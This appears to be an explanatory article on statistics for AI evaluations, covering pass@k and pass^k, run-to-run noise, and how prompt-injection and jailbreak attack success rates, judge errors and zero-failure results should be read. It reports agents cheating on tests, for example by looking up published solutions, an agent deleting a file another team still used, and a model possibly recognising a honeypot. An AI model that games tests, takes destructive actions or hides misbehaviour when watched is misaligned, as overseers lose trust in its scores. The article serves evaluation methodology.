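As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of items the model can ever solve, and pass^k approaches the share it always solves. At large k, neither score measures how often a single attempt succeeds.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the spread as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between items. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same item. When each result is 0 or 1, the correlation equals v / (m(1 − m)), which is 0.55 for A and 0.95 for B.

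A reader who has only the pass@1 score, m, can work out the possible range of pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k, and pass^k between m^k and m. A published pass@k close to m means the model mostly fails the same items each time, while one close to the upper limit means the failures fall on different items from one attempt to the next.

### SRE-Bench and the GPT-6 Astra launch

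When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 55.9% and 68.7%. The benchmark tests reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its compiled file, without the source code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts wrote 19 programs from scratch, so that models could not have seen them in training, and compiled them into 262 files. Each file has six tests, and the model must pass all six to solve the item.

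Sol succeeded on 55.9% of attempts. If it had an equal chance on every item, it would solve 96% of items (1 − 0.441⁴) at least once in four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, so its failures must be concentrated on certain items. Sol solved all 128 network-protocol and file-format items at least once, succeeding on about 94% of attempts at them, but only 16 of the 64 games and 31 of the 64 malware items. All but one of the 82 items it never solved were games or malware.

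Some repeated failures may come from the instructions rather than a lack of skill. When Spence and colleagues added one sentence explaining how the malware items were graded, the pass@1 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. A model that misreads an instruction the same way each time gains little from more attempts.

For Astra, Spence and colleagues published the full spread:

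| Successes in four attempts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 191 | 33 | 23 | 13 | 2 |

Astra's pass^4 is therefore 191/262, or 72.9%. With these counts, the estimators give a pass@2 of 95.3% and a pass@3 of 98.0%, so the second attempt added about 7 points, the third almost 3 and the fourth just over 1. Repetition helped most on the 16 items compiled from a game written in the Rust programming language. Astra solved 36% of these on an average attempt and 94% within four attempts.

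Sol's two published scores limit its pass^4 to between 17% and 52%, so Astra leads on consistency by at least 21 points. Astra's lead on any given item is less certain to carry over to new software, because all 262 items come from only 19 programs.

The 99.2% measures what Astra can produce, not what a user would receive. On 69 items, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and the benchmark's private grader identified the successes afterwards. Spence and colleagues did not test any method for choosing an attempt without the grader's information. Such a method could score anywhere from 72.9% to 99.2% when choosing among four attempts, and picking at random would give 88.0%.

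These runs also had no cybersecurity safeguards or spending limit, a setup that customers could not use. Spence and colleagues separately ran each item once with safeguards on, a standard harness, and limits on steps and time. In these single runs, Astra produced a gradable result on only 181 of the 262 items, largely because it often refused to help. It solved 149, which is 82% of the graded items but 57% of all items.

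### How much results vary between runs

The same inconsistency that separates pass@k from pass^k makes single-run scores noisy. For a fixed set of N items, the standard deviation of a single run's score is

√( (pass@2 − pass^2) / 2N )

This gives 2.7 points for A and 1.0 for B. Repeating the benchmark once could therefore change A's score by several points but would hardly change B's. The formula gives 1.7 points for Astra on SRE-Bench.

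Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, repeating each combination ten times on all 500 items, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and a developer who ran the benchmark once could have reported either score.

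Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. Small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests can still change a word. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" the source in the other. It then looked in different places and solved the item only in the second run. Temperature zero can also make a model perform worse. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 31.4% of items at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero with the same harness.

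Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

runs per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per model and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Even 36 runs would not show that the better model is also better on other software bugs.

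The gaps between the repeated-attempt scores were much larger than the noise in pass@1. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In the other harness, the stronger Devstral-2 scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three measures. Mixed results are also common on other agent benchmarks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, 22.5% of model–item pairs had both successes and failures across runs.

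### Pass^k and the study of reliability

Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents on 115 customer requests to an online shop and 50 to an airline. A language model played the customer, so the wording changed from run to run while the request stayed the same. An attempt succeeded if the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the one correct final state and told the customer everything they had asked to know.

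GPT-4o, the best model they tested, succeeded on 61.2% of attempts at the shop requests, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every request, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it handled some requests very reliably and others erratically. *Beyond pass@1*, a later paper by Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), mistakenly reports this result as "pass@8", which would mean that at least one of eight attempts succeeded, rather than all eight.

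Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where consistency matters. But if a thousand customers each make one request, and their requests resemble the benchmark's, the expected share served correctly is pass@1, not pass^k. Pass^k matters when the same job recurs, or when someone needs to know which jobs they can stop checking. B's owner could learn which 26 items B always fails and give them to a person. A's owner can't do the same for the 30 items that A solves half the time, because the result of one attempt is little help in predicting the next.

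Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure consistency separately from ability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every item of two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 research and file-handling problems for general assistants. The airline part of tau-bench has 50 items, but they used only 26 because the other 24 contained errors. Their outcome-consistency score for an item is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run in five fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly.

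An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every item with mixed results, even if nearly all the runs agreed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, explains the correction and lists the new scores, which range from 0.55 to 0.87. The score can still be too high when there are few runs. For example, five runs can't split evenly, so an item that a model truly solves half the time gets 0.2 on average instead of 0.

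An agent that fails every attempt at an item also gets full marks for outcome consistency on that item. The least accurate agent on Princeton's list has an accuracy of 16.7% and a consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 66.5% accuracy has a consistency of 0.69. Readers therefore need to see accuracy as well as consistency. Pass^k depends on both, so a low pass^k can result from inconsistency or inability.

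Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Their overall reliability score, which combines consistency with other measures such as how well a model copes with reworded instructions, improved much less than accuracy over the two years. The evidence covers only two benchmarks with one harness each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had several successors.

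Longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 items, three times each in two harnesses. In the simpler harness, the average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on items that take a person up to 5 minutes to 52.1% on those that take at least 2 hours. The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. With partial credit, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest pass@1 on the shortest items (94.9%) but ranked fourth on the longest (66.7%).

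Khanal and colleagues call the ranking on the longest items a reliability ranking, but it uses pass@1, so it shows that models lose ability at different rates as work gets longer, not how consistent they are on repeated attempts. They also found that strong models' results varied about two and a half times as much across long items as across short ones, and took this as a sign of capability. Most of the increase follows from arithmetic. Pass/fail results vary more as the average gets closer to 50%, and the strong models' average fell from about 94% on shorter items to 83% on longer ones.

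### When pass@k is the right measure

Pass@k is a fair measure of performance when a checker can identify a correct answer. A mathematician with software that verifies proofs can run a model 100 times and keep the one proof that passes. A programmer with thorough tests can do the same. The 99 failures use time and money but do no harm. Attackers who can keep retrying are in a similar position.

Pass@k is also useful without a checker, as an estimate of what a model can do at least some of the time. A low pass@1 might mean that a model lacks a skill or that it has the skill but rarely uses it. In the Rust game on SRE-Bench, Astra's pass@1 was 36%, but its pass@4 of 94% shows that it could solve most of the items. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs pass@k over several attempts, since a better selector or further training might turn occasional successes into regular ones.

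Both uses depend on a grader that rarely accepts lucky guesses or wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 68%. Weak tests cause a similar problem in programming. If the tests accept 2% of wrong programs, a model that makes 100 independent attempts at a problem it can't solve has an 87% chance of passing at least once.

For work without a checker, the choice of metric depends on what happens to a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between systems that assist people and systems that replace them. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on one job in ten can still be useful, because a programmer reviews its work and can select the good answers. The same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds on its own. Every answer the agent gives takes effect, so pass@1 and pass^k are the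 relevant figures for it.

### What has to accompany the number

A repeated-attempt score is hard to interpret without k, the number of attempts allowed per item. Sol scored 68.7% within four attempts and Astra scored 52.3% in one attempt at low effort, but a chart of those two scores would mostly compare four attempts with one. OpenAI used the same k for both models in its launch post. Evaluators should also report n, the number of attempts they made per item, because a pass@4 score estimated from four attempts is noisier than one estimated from twenty.

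Evaluators also need to account for attempts that never finished. In a trial run by Khanal and colleagues, some models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short items but before the long ones. This raised their apparent pass@1 by up to 15%, because the missing attempts were mostly at harder items.

A score based on picking the best of k answers is relevant only to users who will have the same way of picking. If a developer picks with a private model, pass@1 is more relevant to buyers who don't get that model. Temperature also matters, because varied attempts help pass@k but can hurt pass@1. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If an evaluator reports both scores at their best settings, the scores come from two different configurations.

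Taking token use into account can reverse a comparison. At maximum effort, Sol wrote an average of 241,500 tokens per attempt on SRE-Bench, so its four attempts took almost a million tokens per item to reach 68.7%. Astra solved 72.2% in a single attempt at medium effort, with 34,200 tokens. That single attempt also did better than four Astra attempts at low effort, which solved 67.2% of items at least once and used about 83,000 tokens, more than twice as many.

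A good checker reduces the number of attempts needed, because the user can stop at the first success. With up to four attempts per item, A would need 1.4 attempts on average and B would need 1.8. B needs more despite being more consistent, because it uses all four attempts on each of the 26 items it never solves. Without a checker that can stop the process, both models need all four attempts on every item, plus whatever work the selector requires.

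OpenAI reported that Astra solved 99.2% of items "within four attempts", but not how the correct solutions were identified or how many tokens were used. A fuller statement would be that Astra produced at least one correct solution on 99.2% of items in four attempts at maximum effort, using about 280,000 tokens per item, and that the benchmark's private grader identified the correct solutions.

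## Computing safety rates

Allowing more attempts raises a model's score on a coding benchmark, which makes the model look better. It also raises the score on a safety test, but there the score counts failures, and each attempt gives the system another chance to fail. A developer's model therefore looks safest with one attempt per attack, while a researcher's new attack looks strongest with hundreds. Both may publish their result as an "attack success rate".

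Much of the published data concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows them. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic, largely because it has published more of them. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 did not break rates down by setting or by number of attempts, and that Google's report on Gemini 3 gave relative improvements instead of absolute rates. A company can therefore show more failures because it reports more results, even if its model is no weaker.

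### Three rates from one test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a test of agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Each scenario can be treated as one attack goal. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or 15 out of 2,800. All 15 were in the same scenario. The same results give at least three attack success rates:

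| Rate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 15 successes in 2,800 attempts | 0.54% |
| Per persistent attacker | chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a random scenario | 5.0% |
| Per attack goal | 1 scenario out of 14 broken within 200 attempts | 7.1% |

The middle figure uses the same estimator as pass@k. It gives an attacker with 15 attempts a 70% chance of success in the vulnerable scenario and 0% in the other 13, where no successes were recorded. The average across all 14 scenarios is 5%.

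The per-attempt rate applies when an attacker sends one message to many people. If a thousand agents read it, and their work and the attack resemble the test, about five will follow the hidden instructions. The persistent-attacker rate applies when someone keeps trying the same target. The per-goal rate is most useful to the defender, who can look for the weakness in the one scenario that failed. The per-attempt rate in that scenario was 7.5%, so the 0.54% average greatly understates the risk for anyone whose agent does similar work.

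Anthropic considers 200 attempts a deliberately harsh test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. That is a good reason to publish the single-attempt rate as well, but it doesn't justify leaving out the 200-attempt rate.

Which system looks safer can also depend on whether the rate is per attempt or per goal. In the computer-use test, Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 7.14% of attempts with extended thinking and 6.21% without it, but attackers broke 7 of the 14 scenarios with thinking and 9 without. In a similar coding test with 40 scenarios, Anthropic added probes to Claude Mythos 5 to check incoming content for hidden instructions. The per-attempt rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. These differences may be noise, but someone could argue for either side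 by quoting only one of the two rates.

### How the rate grows with attempts

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a much higher failure rate on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.953^k, and an attacker with 100 attempts would almost always succeed.

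| Attempts | Measured | Equal, independent chances | Two kinds of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The measured curve is flatter because some goals are much harder to achieve than others. The last column assumes that 37% of goals never succeed and that the other 63% have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt. This split comes close to all three measurements. Ten failures make it more likely that the attacker's goal is one that never succeeds, so the chance of success on the next attempt falls to 3.3%. After 50 failures it is about 0.25%.

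Other splits would fit the three figures too. Similar attempts tend to fail together, which can also make the success rate rise more slowly with more attempts. An attacker who fails to achieve a goal in 100 attempts may still succeed in the next thousand, or a better attacker may succeed. The single-attempt rate alone is consistent with a 100-attempt rate anywhere from 4.7% to 99.2%.

The gap between two models also depends on the number of attempts. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1% and 20.0% of the time. Attackers were about 15 times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5 with one attempt (12 to 21 times, given the rounding of 0.2%), but 10 times as likely within 15 attempts. If each attempt against Sol had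 the same independent 3.1% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 37.6% of the time within 15 attempts.

Anthropic quoted the ratio of 10, the less favourable one for its own model. It also pointed out that a single attempt on Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Comparing different numbers of attempts is usually a mistake, but here the extra attempts put Opus 5 at a disadvantage, so the conclusion that Opus 5 is more robust on this benchmark still holds.

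### The attacks behind the rate

An attack success rate depends on both the system and the attacks used against it, so it can change even when the model stays the same. In September, Anthropic published new figures for Opus 5 alongside those for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rates, at 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15.

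Since July, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The Claude 5 models also now ran with a fallback, in which the older Opus 4.8 answered when a safety filter for cybersecurity or biology intervened. Anthropic found that the fallback did not make Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 any less robust on this benchmark, so the new attacks more likely caused the increase in Opus 5's rate. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% was half the July figure for Opus 5, but almost five times lower than Opus 5's rate on the same attacks.

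The coding test shows a much larger effect. In July, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and in September, with the fallback active, 2.68% did. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts. Anthropic treats this result as a stress test, not a forecast, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Even so, the July figure was a poor guide to how often a better-prepared attacker would succeed against Opus 5.

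The ranking also changed. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the older attacker, failing on 9.26% of attempts, but better against the stronger one, failing on 56.87%. The fallback complicates both results. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, so the 9.26% mostly measures Opus 4.8. Outside testers must now keep the filters that trigger the fallback switched on because Anthropic tightened its security rules. Customers get the same fallback, so the rate is a fair measure of the product they use, though a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself.

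Gray Swan collects many of its attacks in public competitions, where contestants tailor them to the models they attack, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic's September comparison leaves out models that contestants had targeted, which makes it fairer but also removes some older models that readers might want to see.

### Averaging over settings

The average attack success rate can be low even when a model is very vulnerable in one setting. VentureBeat reported that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in coding. In graphical interfaces, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's July test had 14 scenarios. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of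 14 runs from 49% to 95%, but even the lower end is far above zero.

The 200-attempt rate is 0% for coding and 78.6% for graphical interfaces. Weighting the two settings equally gives a combined rate of 39%. Weighting every scenario equally gives 20%, if the coding test had 40 scenarios, as it did in July. Both averages describe a mix of uses that few customers have. The coding rate is more useful to a company that only lets the model write code, and the graphical interface rate to one that lets it click through websites.

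Fable 5.1's 1.0% is also an average of this kind. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools.

Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8 produced an even wider range of rates that a headline could use. With extended thinking on, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded, and attacks succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 scenarios (63%). With the strongest safeguards on, 0.08% of attempts succeeded. VentureBeat put the 31% figure in its headline and made clear that it applied before the safeguards engaged.

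### Comparing one response with the best of 392

People who develop attacks can make them look more effective by allowing more attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in research on jailbreaks, which are efforts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the tests measure that quantity accurately.

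One influential paper reported that its new attack succeeded 89% of the time against an open model, Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established attack. For the established attack, the researchers generated one response to each harmful request. For the new one, they generated 392, used a second model to pick the most promising, and counted the attack as successful if that response was harmful. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

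Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample would not help, because the two figures measure different things. The established attack might still be weaker with the same number of tries, but readers cannot tell from the published comparison.

To find out how much the extra responses contributed, the researchers repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests. They generated 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made answers more varied.

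More varied responses did not raise the average chance of success, and they lowered it for many requests. But they also raised the chance for some requests from almost zero to a small one, and 49 tries are often enough for a small chance to produce a success. The researchers concluded that the new attack's high success rate came from combining varied responses with many tries, not from settings that made the model more vulnerable on any single try.

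Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks do better than simple repetition. Another study had reported success rates for 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 tries. Its best result against Llama 2 7B Chat was 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The baseline was the plain request, tried only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain request 50 tries, it succeeded 83% of the time. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. But the result suggests that much of the attacks' apparent strength came from repetition, and that plain requests should get as many tries as the attacks they are compared with.

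Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, so the definition is often hard to check. They also note that the name is misleading, because in jailbreak research the rate is usually the share of attack goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked.

### Errors by the judge

Someone or something also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and that judge is often another AI model. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

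measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks against the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, while the figures for the second system are 90% and 30%. Evaluators need to measure the judge's two error rates separately for each system, because its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

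False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose attacks really succeed 0.2% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 1% of failures. The measured rate is then about 1.2%, and 85% of the recorded successes are false. Repeated attempts make this worse. If each goal gets 392 responses, one flagged response counts as a success, and the judge's errors are independent, the measured success rate would be 98% even against a system that resisted every attack. Where possible, a program that checks whether the harmful action took place is a better judge, and Anthropic uses one in its browser test.

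Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which one attack's success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

The choice of requests can cause a similar error. One widely used set of "harmful" requests includes a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may count as unsafe for responding appropriately.

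### Wrong answers as a share of what?

Safety rates also depend on the denominator, the total by which the evaluator divides the failures. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It divides a model's wrong answers by all its responses that were not correct, including those where it declined to answer. Two invented models, each asked 100 questions, show how much this matters:

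| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 30 | 40 |
| Declined | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 33% | 67% |

X looks worse by Artificial Analysis's measure and better by the other two. The first measure covers only the questions a model can't answer correctly, and X guesses on a larger share of those. A user who asks the same kinds of questions will still get fewer false answers from X, because X can answer more questions correctly.

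The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If X learned the answers to the ten questions it had declined, it would have 70 right and 30 wrong. Its rate would rise from 75% to 100%, even though it would give no more false answers. Accuracy and hallucination rates should therefore be reported together. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

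Estimates of cheating have the same problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking problems and checked every run for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. When models weren't told not to cheat, they cheated in 37.1% of passes. Kouremetis contrasted this with two earlier findings. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs.

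NIST's figure is a share of all logs, including failed runs. Kouremetis's results correspond to 78 cheated passes among 210 passes in 506 runs, so the equivalent figure is at least 15.4%. Kouremetis found far more cheating whether it is measured as a share of all runs or of passes, although the studies also differed in their models and methods. A reader who wants to know how far to trust a benchmark score needs the share of passes that were cheated. When Kouremetis removed the cheated passes, the average score fell from 41.5% to 26.1%.

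### What a score of zero rules out

A system can have a real weakness and still record no failures in a short test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate when no failures are observed. Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

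OpenAI reported a rate of 0% on a honeypot test based on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. A honeypot gives a model a tempting chance to break the rules and records whether it does so. A result of 0% after 30 independent trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to 9.5%. After 300 trials the limit would be 1%, and after 3,000 it would be 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a model given a million such chances could break the rules up to a thousand times. Reports of a 0% rate therefore need to include the number of trials. A model may also score 0% because it recognises the trap, and more trials of the same kind cannot rule that out.

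Trials are often less independent than they look. In Anthropic's browser test, with its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. But ten attempts at one scenario are likely to succeed or fail together. Counting each scenario once gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios that an attacker could break within ten attempts. Both bounds apply only to attacks and scenarios like those in the test.

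The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on that zero. But much of the result came from the safeguards, which cut the attack success rate from 3.70% to zero for Opus 5 and from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5. With the same safeguards, the older Opus 4.8 failed once in 1,290 attempts, so the test could barely distinguish it from Opus 5.

A zero failure rate can also come from a selected group of trials. In the September coding test, Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the safety filter let through, and the filter sent the rest to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests and never followed the hidden instructions, so by the rule of three, its failure rate on such requests is below about 0.8%. Against the stronger attacker, it answered 2,826 requests without a failure, for a bound of about 0.1%. Neither result shows how Fable 5.1 would have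 handled the requests sent to Opus 4.8, which may have contained the more dangerous attacks.

Rates based on very small counts are imprecise. Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1% on the Gray Swan benchmark comes from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02% to 0.16%, a sevenfold range.

### What an average over scenarios means

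Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

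An average cheating rate of 8% across 25 scenarios could mean that an agent occasionally cheats in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two and never in the other 23. A company could keep the second agent away from those two kinds of work, but it would have to supervise the first one all the time. It can only tell which agent it has from the results for each scenario.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that Astra had cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios". That cannot be right, because there were 25 scenarios and cheating in just one would be 4%. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated, so an agent could cheat at least once in every scenario and still have a low score.

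Each scenario contributes at most 4 points to the average. The gap of 3.3 points between Fable 5.2 and Astra could therefore come from a single scenario, while the gap of almost 47 points between Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.2 must involve at least 12. The scenarios are also related. Faisal reports that they take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The repeats make each variant's result less noisy but add no new kinds of temptation. The large gaps are good evidence that the models differ, but the small ones are little help in predicting which model would cheat less in new scenarios.

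Equal weights also treat every kind of cheating as equally serious. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A company might worry more about that than about an agent that exploits a flaw in how it is scored. A separate rate for destructive actions would be more useful to that company than a slightly more precise average.

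### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A test for dangerous capabilities measures skill, but the developer may want a low score and can easily get one by giving the model few attempts. Someone planning to misuse the model may need to succeed only once.

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Eight attempts without a success would be consistent with a true rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. Evaluators should therefore make many attempts and report how many succeeded, along with the chance that an attacker with a realistic budget would succeed at least once.

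Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns reports the median score, out of 32, from eight attempts. It uses a version of each model with less safety training so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. At the highest difficulty, Opus 5 had medians of 23.5 and 26.0 in the two scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.1 later reached 29.5 and 28.5. By then, Anthropic considered the test close to its ceiling, and inconclusive because the targets were simulated users.

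The median is a reasonable estimate of what an operator would get from running one campaign, and one lucky run can't distort it. But it is a poor guide to the best campaign the model can produce, because three of the eight runs could have earned the full 32 points without changing a median of 23.5. An operator who could run eight campaigns and expand the most successful one would care about those three. Publishing all eight scores would show both the typical result and the best one.

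## Reporting the best of many runs, settings or versions

By the time a model launches, its developer usually has more than one complete score on the same benchmark, which may come from repeated runs, different effort levels or harnesses, or slightly different versions of the model. Publishing the highest score differs from best-of-k, in which a selector picks one answer per item, because the developer chooses between total scores after grading. The highest score may come from a better setting or version, but it also tends to come from a lucky run.

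### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants of a model and reports the highest score. Each score is the same true score plus an error. The errors average zero, but the largest of them is usually positive, so the reported score is too high on average. This bias is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

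The size of the excess is easy to work out if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Measure each error in standard errors, and let Φ(x) be the chance that one error falls below x. The chance that all N fall below x is then Φ(x)^N. The average value of the largest error is

e(N) = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. This gives 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On 500 items with a true score of 75%, the standard error is 1.94 points, so the best of ten equal variants scores about 78%, or 3.0 points too high.

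Errors on a benchmark are seldom independent, because the variants answer the same items. If the items happen to be easy for this kind of model, every variant scores too high. Let r be the correlation between two variants' errors. Each error then splits into a shared part, √r × Z, and a part of its own, √(1−r) × ε, where Z and the εs are independent. The shared part moves all the variants together, so it has no effect on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the variants' own parts contribute:

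expected excess = √(1−r) × e(N) × SE

| Variants tested | Independent errors | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer brings some real improvement. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, and their independent errors have the same standard deviation. On average, the winner then scores 4.2 points above the mean of the ten, but only half of that lead is a true advantage. The developer is right to release the winner, but its reported score is 2.1 points too high. Retesting the winner on new items would give a score without this bias.

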